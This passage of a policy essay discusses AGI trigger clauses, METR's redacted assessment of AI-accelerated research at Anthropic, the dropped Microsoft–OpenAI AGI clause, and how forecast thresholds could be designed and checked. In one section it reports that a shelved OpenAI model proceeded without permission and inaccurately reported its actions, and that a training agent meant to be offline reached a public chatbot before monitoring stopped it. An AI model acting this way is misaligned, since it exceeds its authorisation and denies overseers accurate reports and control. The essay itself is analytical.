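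A rival explanation is that Anthropic sped up by training its models to reason at length, as OpenAI may have done earlier. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained this way. AI agents weren't good enough then to have been the cause. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later.

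METR agreed that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That reply isn't enough on its own because, by nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR's reasons for the 80 percent estimate may have included a better answer, but Anthropic removed most of them from the public version.

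In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model in October said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. A gain for one person also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

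A twelvefold gain for individuals could nevertheless be compatible with a doubling overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the full report. In her model, a company's progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. If the two matter equally,

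rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

With *C* unchanged, making algorithms improve *g* times as fast requires *g*² times as much labour, so improving them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and she puts the necessary gain at perhaps tenfold, close to the 12 in the polls.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the weight given to labour. Without the adjustment for easy discoveries, and with *g* = 2.5, the necessary gain in labour is 2.5 to the power of 1 divided by that weight. This is 6.25 if labour and computing power matter equally (a weight of 0.5), 3.7 if labour has a weight of 0.7, and 21 if it has a weight of 0.3. The polls are consistent with METR's estimate, but they would also have been consistent with many others.

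### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. METR wrote that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

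One removed section dealt with bottlenecks. METR had found no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident. This finding is among the most important for a two-year forecast, and readers have almost no evidence to check it against.

Anthropic told METR that the removed information could speed up other developers. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

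This reason should be taken seriously, because a rival that learned how Anthropic had doubled its pace could copy the method, and in the race models, safety is lower when competitors are closer together. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous rather than merely valuable.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. The argument over Ord's objection shows the problem this causes. Rodriguez quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of the evidence that Anthropic had left in. If he is right, outsiders have been debating the weaker part of the case. Flaws in the chart shouldn't change their view of METR's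 conclusion much, and they can't examine the stronger evidence.

METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. There are some reasons to trust that judgement. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data and ended up convinced by it. But METR needs Anthropic's permission for its next visit, and even the people who saw everything weren't unanimous. Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubling to "most" of the METR staff who worked on it.

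METR's terms were at least better than in June, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In November METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

METR's estimate mattered to Anthropic because the company had set itself a threshold at almost the same level. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than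 growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa quotes this wording and describes a more hesitant private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

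In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's position then changed quickly, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, drawing on the prospectus for the company's public share offering.

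| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public risk report | Not yet a factor of two |
| September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic, amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that July's models had crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it |
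| 9 November | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hasn't met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it |

Anthropic's last two statements could both be true. Zinner explains that the system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

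The word "expect" in the threshold made this possible. If METR's confidence interval for the index is treated as a probability distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true speed-up exceeds two is between about 37 and 56 percent, depending on whether the distribution is centred on 1.9 or on the middle of the interval. The measurements alone might therefore never have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and two people could honestly disagree about it after looking at the same chart.

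They could also disagree about the starting point. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic had progressed faster for a sustained period before then, the recent pace would be a smaller multiple of that rate. They could dispute the second condition too. On METR's guess of 80 percent, AI alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.8 times its earlier level. Someone who wanted AI alone to account for the doubling could say that Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold, though Cotra's summary doesn't set that requirement.

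Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published, but it had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had newer data of its own. The timing is therefore weak evidence that METR changed the company's mind. METR's work did make the old wording hard to keep, because an outside body had publicly reported that the August claim was doubtful.

Declaring the threshold met also required a much smaller sacrifice than honouring the Charter clause would. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic planned, by the time it met the threshold, to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development. The threshold doesn't require Anthropic to help a rival, and in February the company had dropped its general pledge to pause. Rodriguez found that it had said only that it was evaluating the implications. The episode shows that a developer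 will sometimes admit to meeting a forecast-based threshold of its own, but not that it would do so if the admission meant having to stop competing.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. The prospectus soon showed where Anthropic stood against the policy, but it is unclear whether the company has published the analysis.

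### From a rate of progress to a chance of success

An outside body with this much access can verify inputs, such as how much computing power a company used and how many people it employed. It can include unreleased models when it measures trends. It can also compare a company's public statements with its internal ones, which is how METR found the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97. This information would help someone estimate a rival's chance of building AGI within two years, but it doesn't provide the probability itself.

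On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year on AECI, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025. If an agreement treated a score 50 points above today's best model as AGI, Anthropic would pass that level within two years at the current pace, gaining 58 points. If Ord is right that the underlying rate is only 1.4 times the old one, it would gain about 43 and fall short. An estimator would probably put the chance of success above one half if they believed METR and below one half if they believed Ord.

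Better access to Anthropic's records might settle the dispute between METR and Ord, since the missing evidence is directly relevant to it. But it wouldn't show whether 50 points is the right level, because the records contain no example of AGI to compare with.

The rate can be tested fairly soon. From the end of October 2026 to the end of April 2027, Anthropic's best model should gain 14 or 15 points if METR's trend continues, and about 11 if Ord's does. One unusually big training run could hide a four-point gap, but several such periods would be informative. METR also received Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. If it can later compare them with the actual results, it will learn something about how well the company predicts its own progress. The two-year forecast can't be tested this way before OpenAI has to act on it.

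The Charter clause also calls for a judgement about which company is ahead. A company's speed relative to its own past doesn't settle that, because a project can double its pace and still be behind. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan in which METR would assess companies separately and combine the results, and in a pilot in spring 2026 METR had inside access to four rival companies. An estimator would need that sort of access to tell OpenAI whether a competitor was closer to AGI than OpenAI was.

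When the field is moving quickly, findings from a visit of a few months can also go out of date soon after it ends. METR's work at Anthropic ended on 29 October, and by 10 November the company had changed its position on the threshold. A trigger with a rolling two-year window needs a new estimate every quarter or so, and an outside team that starts from scratch each time would spend most of the quarter collecting data.

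Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work continuously inside a company, could avoid this. Dario Amodei called for them in September as part of his proposal to pace AI development, and McCandlish says they will be separate from METR's assessment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the prospectus indicates Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators on its own but will take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry does. The evaluators could watch training runs from the start, including those that fail, so the company would have less opportunity to choose which results to show. But evaluators who spent years among the engineers might come to share their assumptions, and Anthropic would still have to decide how much of what they learned could be shared outside the company.

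## Triggers that have been tried, in AI and elsewhere

Having outsiders check an estimate achieves nothing if the companies rewrite the trigger before it takes effect. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a trigger tied to AGI for almost seven years, and the two companies removed it before anyone had used it.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial, defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Microsoft would have no licence to an AGI system, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. VentureBeat questioned what it meant to leave that decision to six people.

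Under this contract, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations to Microsoft, its biggest investor. OpenAI therefore had a reason to claim AGI, whereas the Charter clause gives it a reason to deny that AGI is close. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would make the declaration too early.

The companies then reportedly added the $100 billion profit test. According to The Information's account of their 2023 agreement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems had to have "the ability to generate" that sum, which was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for its own return. The two figures are close, which suggests that the test was meant to let Microsoft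 earn the return it expected before it lost access.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* suggested that the threshold could be many years away, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording refers to the ability to make the required profits, so a system that had earned nothing could have met the test if somebody judged that it would eventually earn enough. Even the financial definition might therefore have required a forecast.

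By the summer of 2025 the clause had become a serious dispute. Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was sceptical, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business, and The Decoder wrote, again citing The Information, that Microsoft was withholding it in order to get the clause removed. (A witness at the Musk trial later said that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request, as GeekWire reported. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft merely delayed.)

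OpenAI and Microsoft compromised in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Once the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But it would keep its rights to models and products, including any AGI, until 2032, so a declaration mattered less than it had in 2019. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would recognise AGI.

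The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration, but the panel could have done nothing if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet. Under the Charter clause, OpenAI gains by delay, so a panel for that clause would have to be able to open a case itself.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, but they abandoned both two months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments are capped at a total that The Information put at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

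| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft has no licence to the AGI |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors | Microsoft loses access |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Revenue sharing and some of Microsoft's rights end |
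| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never formally declared AGI under the contract, and the panel never had a case to decide. Nobody found out whether experts could have agreed on what the definition meant, or whether OpenAI's board would have acted against Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of the business. When Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, his opinion no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft, though a year earlier it could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

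### Anthropic's dropped pledge, and the restraint that followed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise closer to the Charter clause, which was to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

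After the change, Anthropic's promise to pause still covers the case where it is well ahead, but no longer covers a close race. There is a reasonable argument for this, because a company that is well ahead can pause without losing its place, while one in a close race may give the lead to somebody less careful. But in the models of Armstrong and others, companies cut the most corners in close races, so Anthropic withdrew the promise where competition is most dangerous.

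Later in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI held back anyway. In early September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reaching that threshold didn't stop OpenAI from beginning to release the model within days, but it did restrict one dangerous use. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving it the day before its annual developer conference. It had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. It also performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the original report didn't identify them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety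 systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

This is good evidence that tests can stop a release, but the press accounts mention no score that the model had to reach. Jain described a trade-off between the model's persistence on difficult tasks, which OpenAI had increased, and the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. Another company could have released the model after seeing the same results.

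Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September, during training, an agent that was supposed to be working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with outside tools, until it had better safeguards. Even inside one company with a clear alarm, stopping the run took about ten times as long as detecting the problem.

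Anthropic also slowed down, postponing pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help develop a successor. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that Amodei called the steps precautionary and said that no specific incident had prompted them and that the delay could last longer if work on safeguards went too slowly. News of the steps came about three weeks after Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-driven acceleration had been met, but this timing doesn't show that the threshold caused them. In the same week, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

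### Rewriting thresholds, or learning from them

A cynical reading of this history is that companies rewrite a threshold when they get close to it. Microsoft and OpenAI fought over the AGI clause when OpenAI's executives thought they might soon be able to use it. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. A threshold also can't constrain a company beforehand if the company defines it only on reaching it. The Decoder reported that Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, intended to "define what that means" when they had built their automated AI researcher in 2028.

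A kinder reading is that people write poor thresholds when they know little and improve them as they learn. The 2019 definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars, so it had to change. Adding the panel was an improvement because OpenAI no longer made the final decision. Altman had by then called AGI "not a super useful term", and sensible business partners in any industry might replace a vague condition with fixed dates and a cap on payments.

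Learning explains the companies' changes in wording better than it explains their removal of the consequences. If companies were only learning, they would sometimes make their rules stricter, and they have. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a new restriction, and the panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI when that suited it. But Microsoft and OpenAI didn't replace the AGI test with a more precise one, and Anthropic could have specified what counted as adequate safeguards and still promised to pause without them.

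The commitments that survived in 2026 required relatively small sacrifices. OpenAI restricted a feature and gave up a release, and Anthropic accepted a delay of weeks. The two companies dropped commitments that could have required much more, including an open-ended pause. This is a small sample, and the AGI clause is a poor example of a broken promise because Microsoft agreed to drop it. Still, the Charter clause is also a commitment that could require a large sacrifice, and OpenAI can change it without a partner's consent. An agreement could at least require a year's notice of any change, or forbid changes once the estimate has passed 25 percent.

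### Paying for relief before a flood

Aid agencies have also used probability triggers. In 2020 the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund, which usually pays for relief after a disaster has begun, agreed to pay before a flood on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh if the forecast probability of severe flooding was high enough.

The trigger had two stages, both based on forecasts for the Bahadurabad gauging station. The first used the Global Flood Awareness System, a European computer model that combines weather forecasts with a simulation of river flow. Aid agencies would get ready if the model gave a more than 50% chance, up to 15 days ahead, that the river's flow would exceed a one-in-five-year flood for three days in a row. The second stage used the Bangladeshi government's own forecast, which looked up to five days ahead. The fund would release the money if this forecast put the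 water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level.

The forecasts passed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The fund released about $5.2 million to three UN agencies, which had already planned how to use it. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households, and other agencies supplied animal feed, storage drums and hygiene kits. Severe flooding followed. Ashley Pople and colleagues studied the payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) and found that households that received the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood and were eating better three months later. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

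### The asteroid that reached 3 percent

Astronomers set their threshold far lower. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a formal notification when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. If the asteroid is bigger than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, a second group of space agencies also starts considering missions to deflect it.

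Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, and it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA, the European Space Agency and an Italian group called NEODyS each calculated the probability of impact from the same public measurements of its position. The probability passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notification on 29 January. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February. The space agencies discussed the asteroid but didn't start a deflection mission.

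The estimate rose before it fell because better measurements narrowed the range of possible orbits, not because astronomers had made a mistake in January or February. If an asteroid is equally likely to cross any point on a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of that line, the chance of an impact is 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. If further measurements shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

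### What an AI trigger would lack

An AI trigger would lack the track record that supports flood and asteroid forecasts. Hydrologists can run a flood model on past monsoons and compare the results with gauge measurements. Astronomers have predicted the positions of many thousands of asteroids and checked those predictions against later observations.

People could also more easily dispute whether the event had happened, because no instrument measures "most economically valuable work" the way a gauge at a named station measures the height of the river. The evidence would be less open too. Three teams could check each other's calculations for 2024 YR4 because they all had the measurements, whereas a leading project controls most of the data about itself and can gain from the result. And OpenAI's decision to help a rival would change the probability being estimated, whereas predictions don't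 change an asteroid's course.

The other big difference is how much harm a false alarm does. A family that receives $53 before a predicted flood keeps the money if the flood never comes, and a needless asteroid notification mostly takes up telescope and meeting time. If OpenAI responded to a false alarm, it would give up its own work to help a company that then failed.

This difference should affect where people set a threshold. Let *C* be the cost of acting when the event wouldn't have happened, and *B* the benefit of acting when it would. If the probability is *p*, acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

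*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

A threshold of 1 percent makes sense if *B* is 99 times *C*, and one of 50 percent makes sense if the two are equal. Nothing in the Charter suggests that OpenAI worked out its figure this way. If a race to AGI risks a catastrophe, the world may gain much more from stopping it than OpenAI would lose, which would justify a lower threshold. OpenAI, counting mostly its own losses, might prefer a higher one.

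An agreement between AI companies could still copy the division of tasks in Bangladesh, where everyone knew which forecast applied at each stage, who would release the money and what the agencies would do with it. The Charter leaves all of this to later negotiation.

### How often a forecast reaches 50 percent

Forecasts can also cross a threshold and fall back, as the one for 2024 YR4 did, and it is possible to work out how often this should happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a project a 20 percent chance of building AGI by the end of 2028 and keeps updating the forecast until then. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the average of all the forecasts they might make next month is also 20 percent, because someone who expects to say 30 percent next month should already be saying 30 percent.

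Let *q* be the chance that the forecast ever reaches 50 percent. When it does, the project will go on to succeed at least half the time. The chance of reaching 50 percent and then succeeding can't be more than the overall chance of success, so

0.5 × *q* ≤ 0.20, and *q* ≤ 0.40.

Out of 100 such projects, 20 succeed. If the forecasts change in small steps, all 20 pass through 50 percent before succeeding, and another 20 reach 50 percent and then fail. OpenAI would stop competing 40 times, half of them for projects that later fail. Those false alarms wouldn't be evidence of bad forecasting. There are fewer of them if important news arrives all at once. For example, if forecasts jump from below 50 percent straight to 80, at most 25 of the 100 projects can set off the trigger, and only five of those fail.

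By the same rule, when the asteroid's chance of impact was 1 percent, the chance that the estimate would ever reach 3.1 percent was at most 1/3.1, or 32 percent. The rise was fairly unusual but not extraordinary.

The 40 percent limit applies only to a fixed event. With a rolling two-year window, the event being forecast changes as the window moves, so the forecast can rise predictably. Suppose everyone expects a project's hazard rate for success to be 0.1 a year in 2027 and 2028 and 0.4 a year afterwards. At the start of 2027, its chance of success within two years is 18 percent. If it hasn't succeeded by the start of 2029, which is 82 percent likely, the forecast will be 55 percent. OpenAI could then expect the trigger two years in advance and have time to prepare or to rewrite the Charter.

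### Reducing the false alarms

Using two stages, as in Bangladesh, can reduce the damage from false alarms. Suppose the first stage begins when a project's estimated chance of success reaches 25 percent, and OpenAI stops competing when it reaches 50 percent. Of 100 projects that start at 20 percent, up to 80 would reach the first stage and up to 40 the second. If both stages rely on the same forecast, the first stage gives OpenAI time to prepare but doesn't change how often it stops competing, including for projects that later fail.

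The second stage reduces false alarms if it brings in new evidence. Suppose assessors with access to confidential results examine the 40 projects that reach 50 percent, and find that 20 have an 80 percent chance of success and 20 have a 20 percent chance. If OpenAI stops only for the first group, it stops 20 times, and four of those projects fail. It also doesn't stop for four projects in the second group that succeed.

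A persistence requirement would make OpenAI wait to see whether the forecast stays high. Suppose that, three months after reaching 50 percent, half of the 40 forecasts have risen to 70 percent and half have fallen to 30 percent. OpenAI stops competing with the 20 projects whose forecasts rose, and six of those projects fail. Six of the other 20 projects succeed, though OpenAI may get another chance to stop competing with them if their forecasts recover.

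Requiring persistence helps even more when the estimates contain random errors. Suppose a rival's true chance is 40 percent throughout, and each quarterly estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each estimate then has a 16 percent chance of being above 50. Over eight quarters, the chance of at least one estimate above 50 is 1 − 0.84⁸, or 75 percent, but the chance of two in a row is only about 15 percent. These figures assume independent errors. If the same team uses the same mistaken assumption every quarter, waiting won't correct the error.

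The third change is to set a lower level for resuming, so that OpenAI stops competing at 50 percent but starts again only if the forecast falls to, say, 30. Without a gap between the two levels, small changes in the forecast could make OpenAI stop and restart repeatedly. If it resumed at 49 percent, a forecast moving in small steps would make it stop about 25 times on average before the question was settled, compared with 1.75 times if it resumed at 30 percent.

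These averages can be calculated from a forecast of 50 percent, which must eventually either fall to 30 or reach 100. Because the forecast's expected value can't change, the chance that it falls to 30 is (100 − 50)/(100 − 30), or 5/7. From 30 percent, the chance that it climbs back to 50 is 30/50, or 3/5. After each stop, the chance of another one is therefore 5/7 × 3/5 = 3/7, and the average number of stops is 1/(1 − 3/7) = 1.75.

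| Rule | Projects for which OpenAI stops, out of 100 | How many of those fail | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% | 40 | 20 | Half of the stops are for projects that fail |
| Stop at 50% if a confidential assessment agrees | 20 | 4 | Misses 4 successes and needs access to secrets |
| Stop if the forecast is still above 50% three months later | 20 | 6 | Loses three months and may miss 6 successes |
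| Stop at 50%, release at 30% | 40 | 20, but OpenAI is released from all of them | Also released, at least for a time, from about 9 projects that succeed |

The counts in the middle two rows depend on the invented splits, while the others follow from calibration and small steps. An agreement could combine all three changes, but it would then respond more slowly to a rival that really was about to build AGI.

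The release level also works only for OpenAI's promise to stop competing, not for its promise to assist, because OpenAI can't easily take back assistance it has already given. It would therefore be sensible for OpenAI to stop competing at 50 percent and lend staff only after the estimate had stayed high for longer.

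## Checking a private estimate without publishing the secrets behind it

The stopping rule with the fewest false alarms relied on assessors who had seen a project's confidential results. A developer may refuse to share those results for fear that its methods will leak. But it could seal a forecast and reveal it later, or disclose only whether its estimate has crossed the threshold. Outsiders can also observe things that are hard to hide, such as data centres, and the law can require developers to disclose some facts.

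### Sealed forecasts

A company can prove in 2029 what it forecast in 2027 without revealing the forecast at the time. It can do this with a cryptographic hash function, a formula that turns any document into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Anyone with the document can calculate its fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the document. Changing a single digit in the document changes the fingerprint completely.

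Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the leading project writes, "If OpenAI keeps competing and gives us no help, the chance that we build AGI by the end of 2028 is 62 percent." It adds a long random number, calculates the fingerprint of the sentence and number together, and publishes only that fingerprint. In January 2029 it publishes the sentence and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. If the project has changed 62 to 48, the fingerprints won't match. If the project hadn't added the random number, a competitor could find the estimate in less than a second by trying all 101 whole percentages in the sentence.

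A sealed forecast proves nothing if the company has also prepared the opposite forecast with the same digital fingerprint. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007), Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a fingerprint as supposed proof that they knew who would win. They had made twelve documents with that fingerprint, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. They did this by exploiting weaknesses in an old formula called MD5, mostly using a PlayStation 3. An agreement should therefore specify a formula with no known weakness of this kind, such as SHA-256.

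A company can also cheat without breaking the formula, by publishing many fingerprints and opening only the forecast that turned out best. With ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed forecasts cover every combination of answers, so one will be entirely correct. To prevent this, the agreement could set up a public register that accepts one fingerprint per company per quarter, and give the worst possible score to any company that doesn't open its forecast on time. A possible model is the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a technical standard for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Operators can add entries but not remove them, so people can spot a certificate that shouldn't exist. According to the standard, such logs could hold any kind of data.

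Sealing a forecast also keeps it from changing its own outcome, because nobody can react to a number they haven't seen. But OpenAI can't react either, because if the project's estimate passes 50 percent in 2027, OpenAI won't find out until 2029. Sealed forecasts are more useful for building a track record on questions that take months to settle, such as the log-perplexity of the project's next base model.

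### Scoring secret forecasts in Canada

Researchers have already scored a large set of secret forecasts after their outcomes were known. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

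Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged what had happened. Both judged the same 50 forecasts as a test, and they agreed on 90 percent of them. Mandel and Barnes then scored 1,514 forecasts and found that 94 percent were on the right side of one half. The average Brier penalty was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was caution, since events they called likely happened more often than they forecast and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this by raising the odds to the power of 2.2, which reduced the typical gap between forecasts and frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. For example, a forecast of 60 percent, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 71 percent. The correction leaves even odds unchanged, so it can never move a forecast across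 a 50 percent threshold. It would matter for an early-warning threshold of 25 percent, because it turns a 25 percent forecast into 8 percent. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

The study shows that secret forecasts can be checked, but a forecast of AGI would be harder to score. There were hundreds of Canadian forecasts, mostly about the following year or so. Even so, about a fifth of those with numbers were too vague to be clearly judged right or wrong. Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, which are the kind the Charter clause needs. The analysts had careers to protect, but they did not stand to gain a competitor's computers. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) reports that Barnes had worked at the secretariat, so the researchers were not complete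 outsiders.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), who reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research, observe that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. AI companies may not track theirs either unless an agreement requires it.

### Comparing two secret numbers

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth. A solution would let OpenAI and a rival compare the rival's estimate with OpenAI's threshold without either revealing its number. OpenAI might keep its threshold secret to discourage the rival from exaggerating.

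Suppose OpenAI's threshold is 55 percent and the rival's estimate is 60. OpenAI sets out 20 locked boxes, labelled 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. It puts a "stop" note in every box labelled above 55 and a "continue" note in the rest. The rival, unobserved, opens only the box labelled 60, reads "stop", and destroys the others. It now knows that its estimate is above the threshold, but not what the threshold is. When it reports the answer, OpenAI learns that the estimate is above 55 percent without learning that it is 60. Cryptographers replace the boxes with encrypted messages so that the rival can read exactly one and OpenAI can't tell which.

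OpenAI could publish a fingerprint of its threshold beforehand, which would stop it from changing the threshold later. The agreement would also have to limit how often the companies make the comparison. If OpenAI could choose a new threshold each time, seven rounds would be enough to find any estimate that is a whole-number percentage, because each round can halve the possibilities and 2⁷ is 128.

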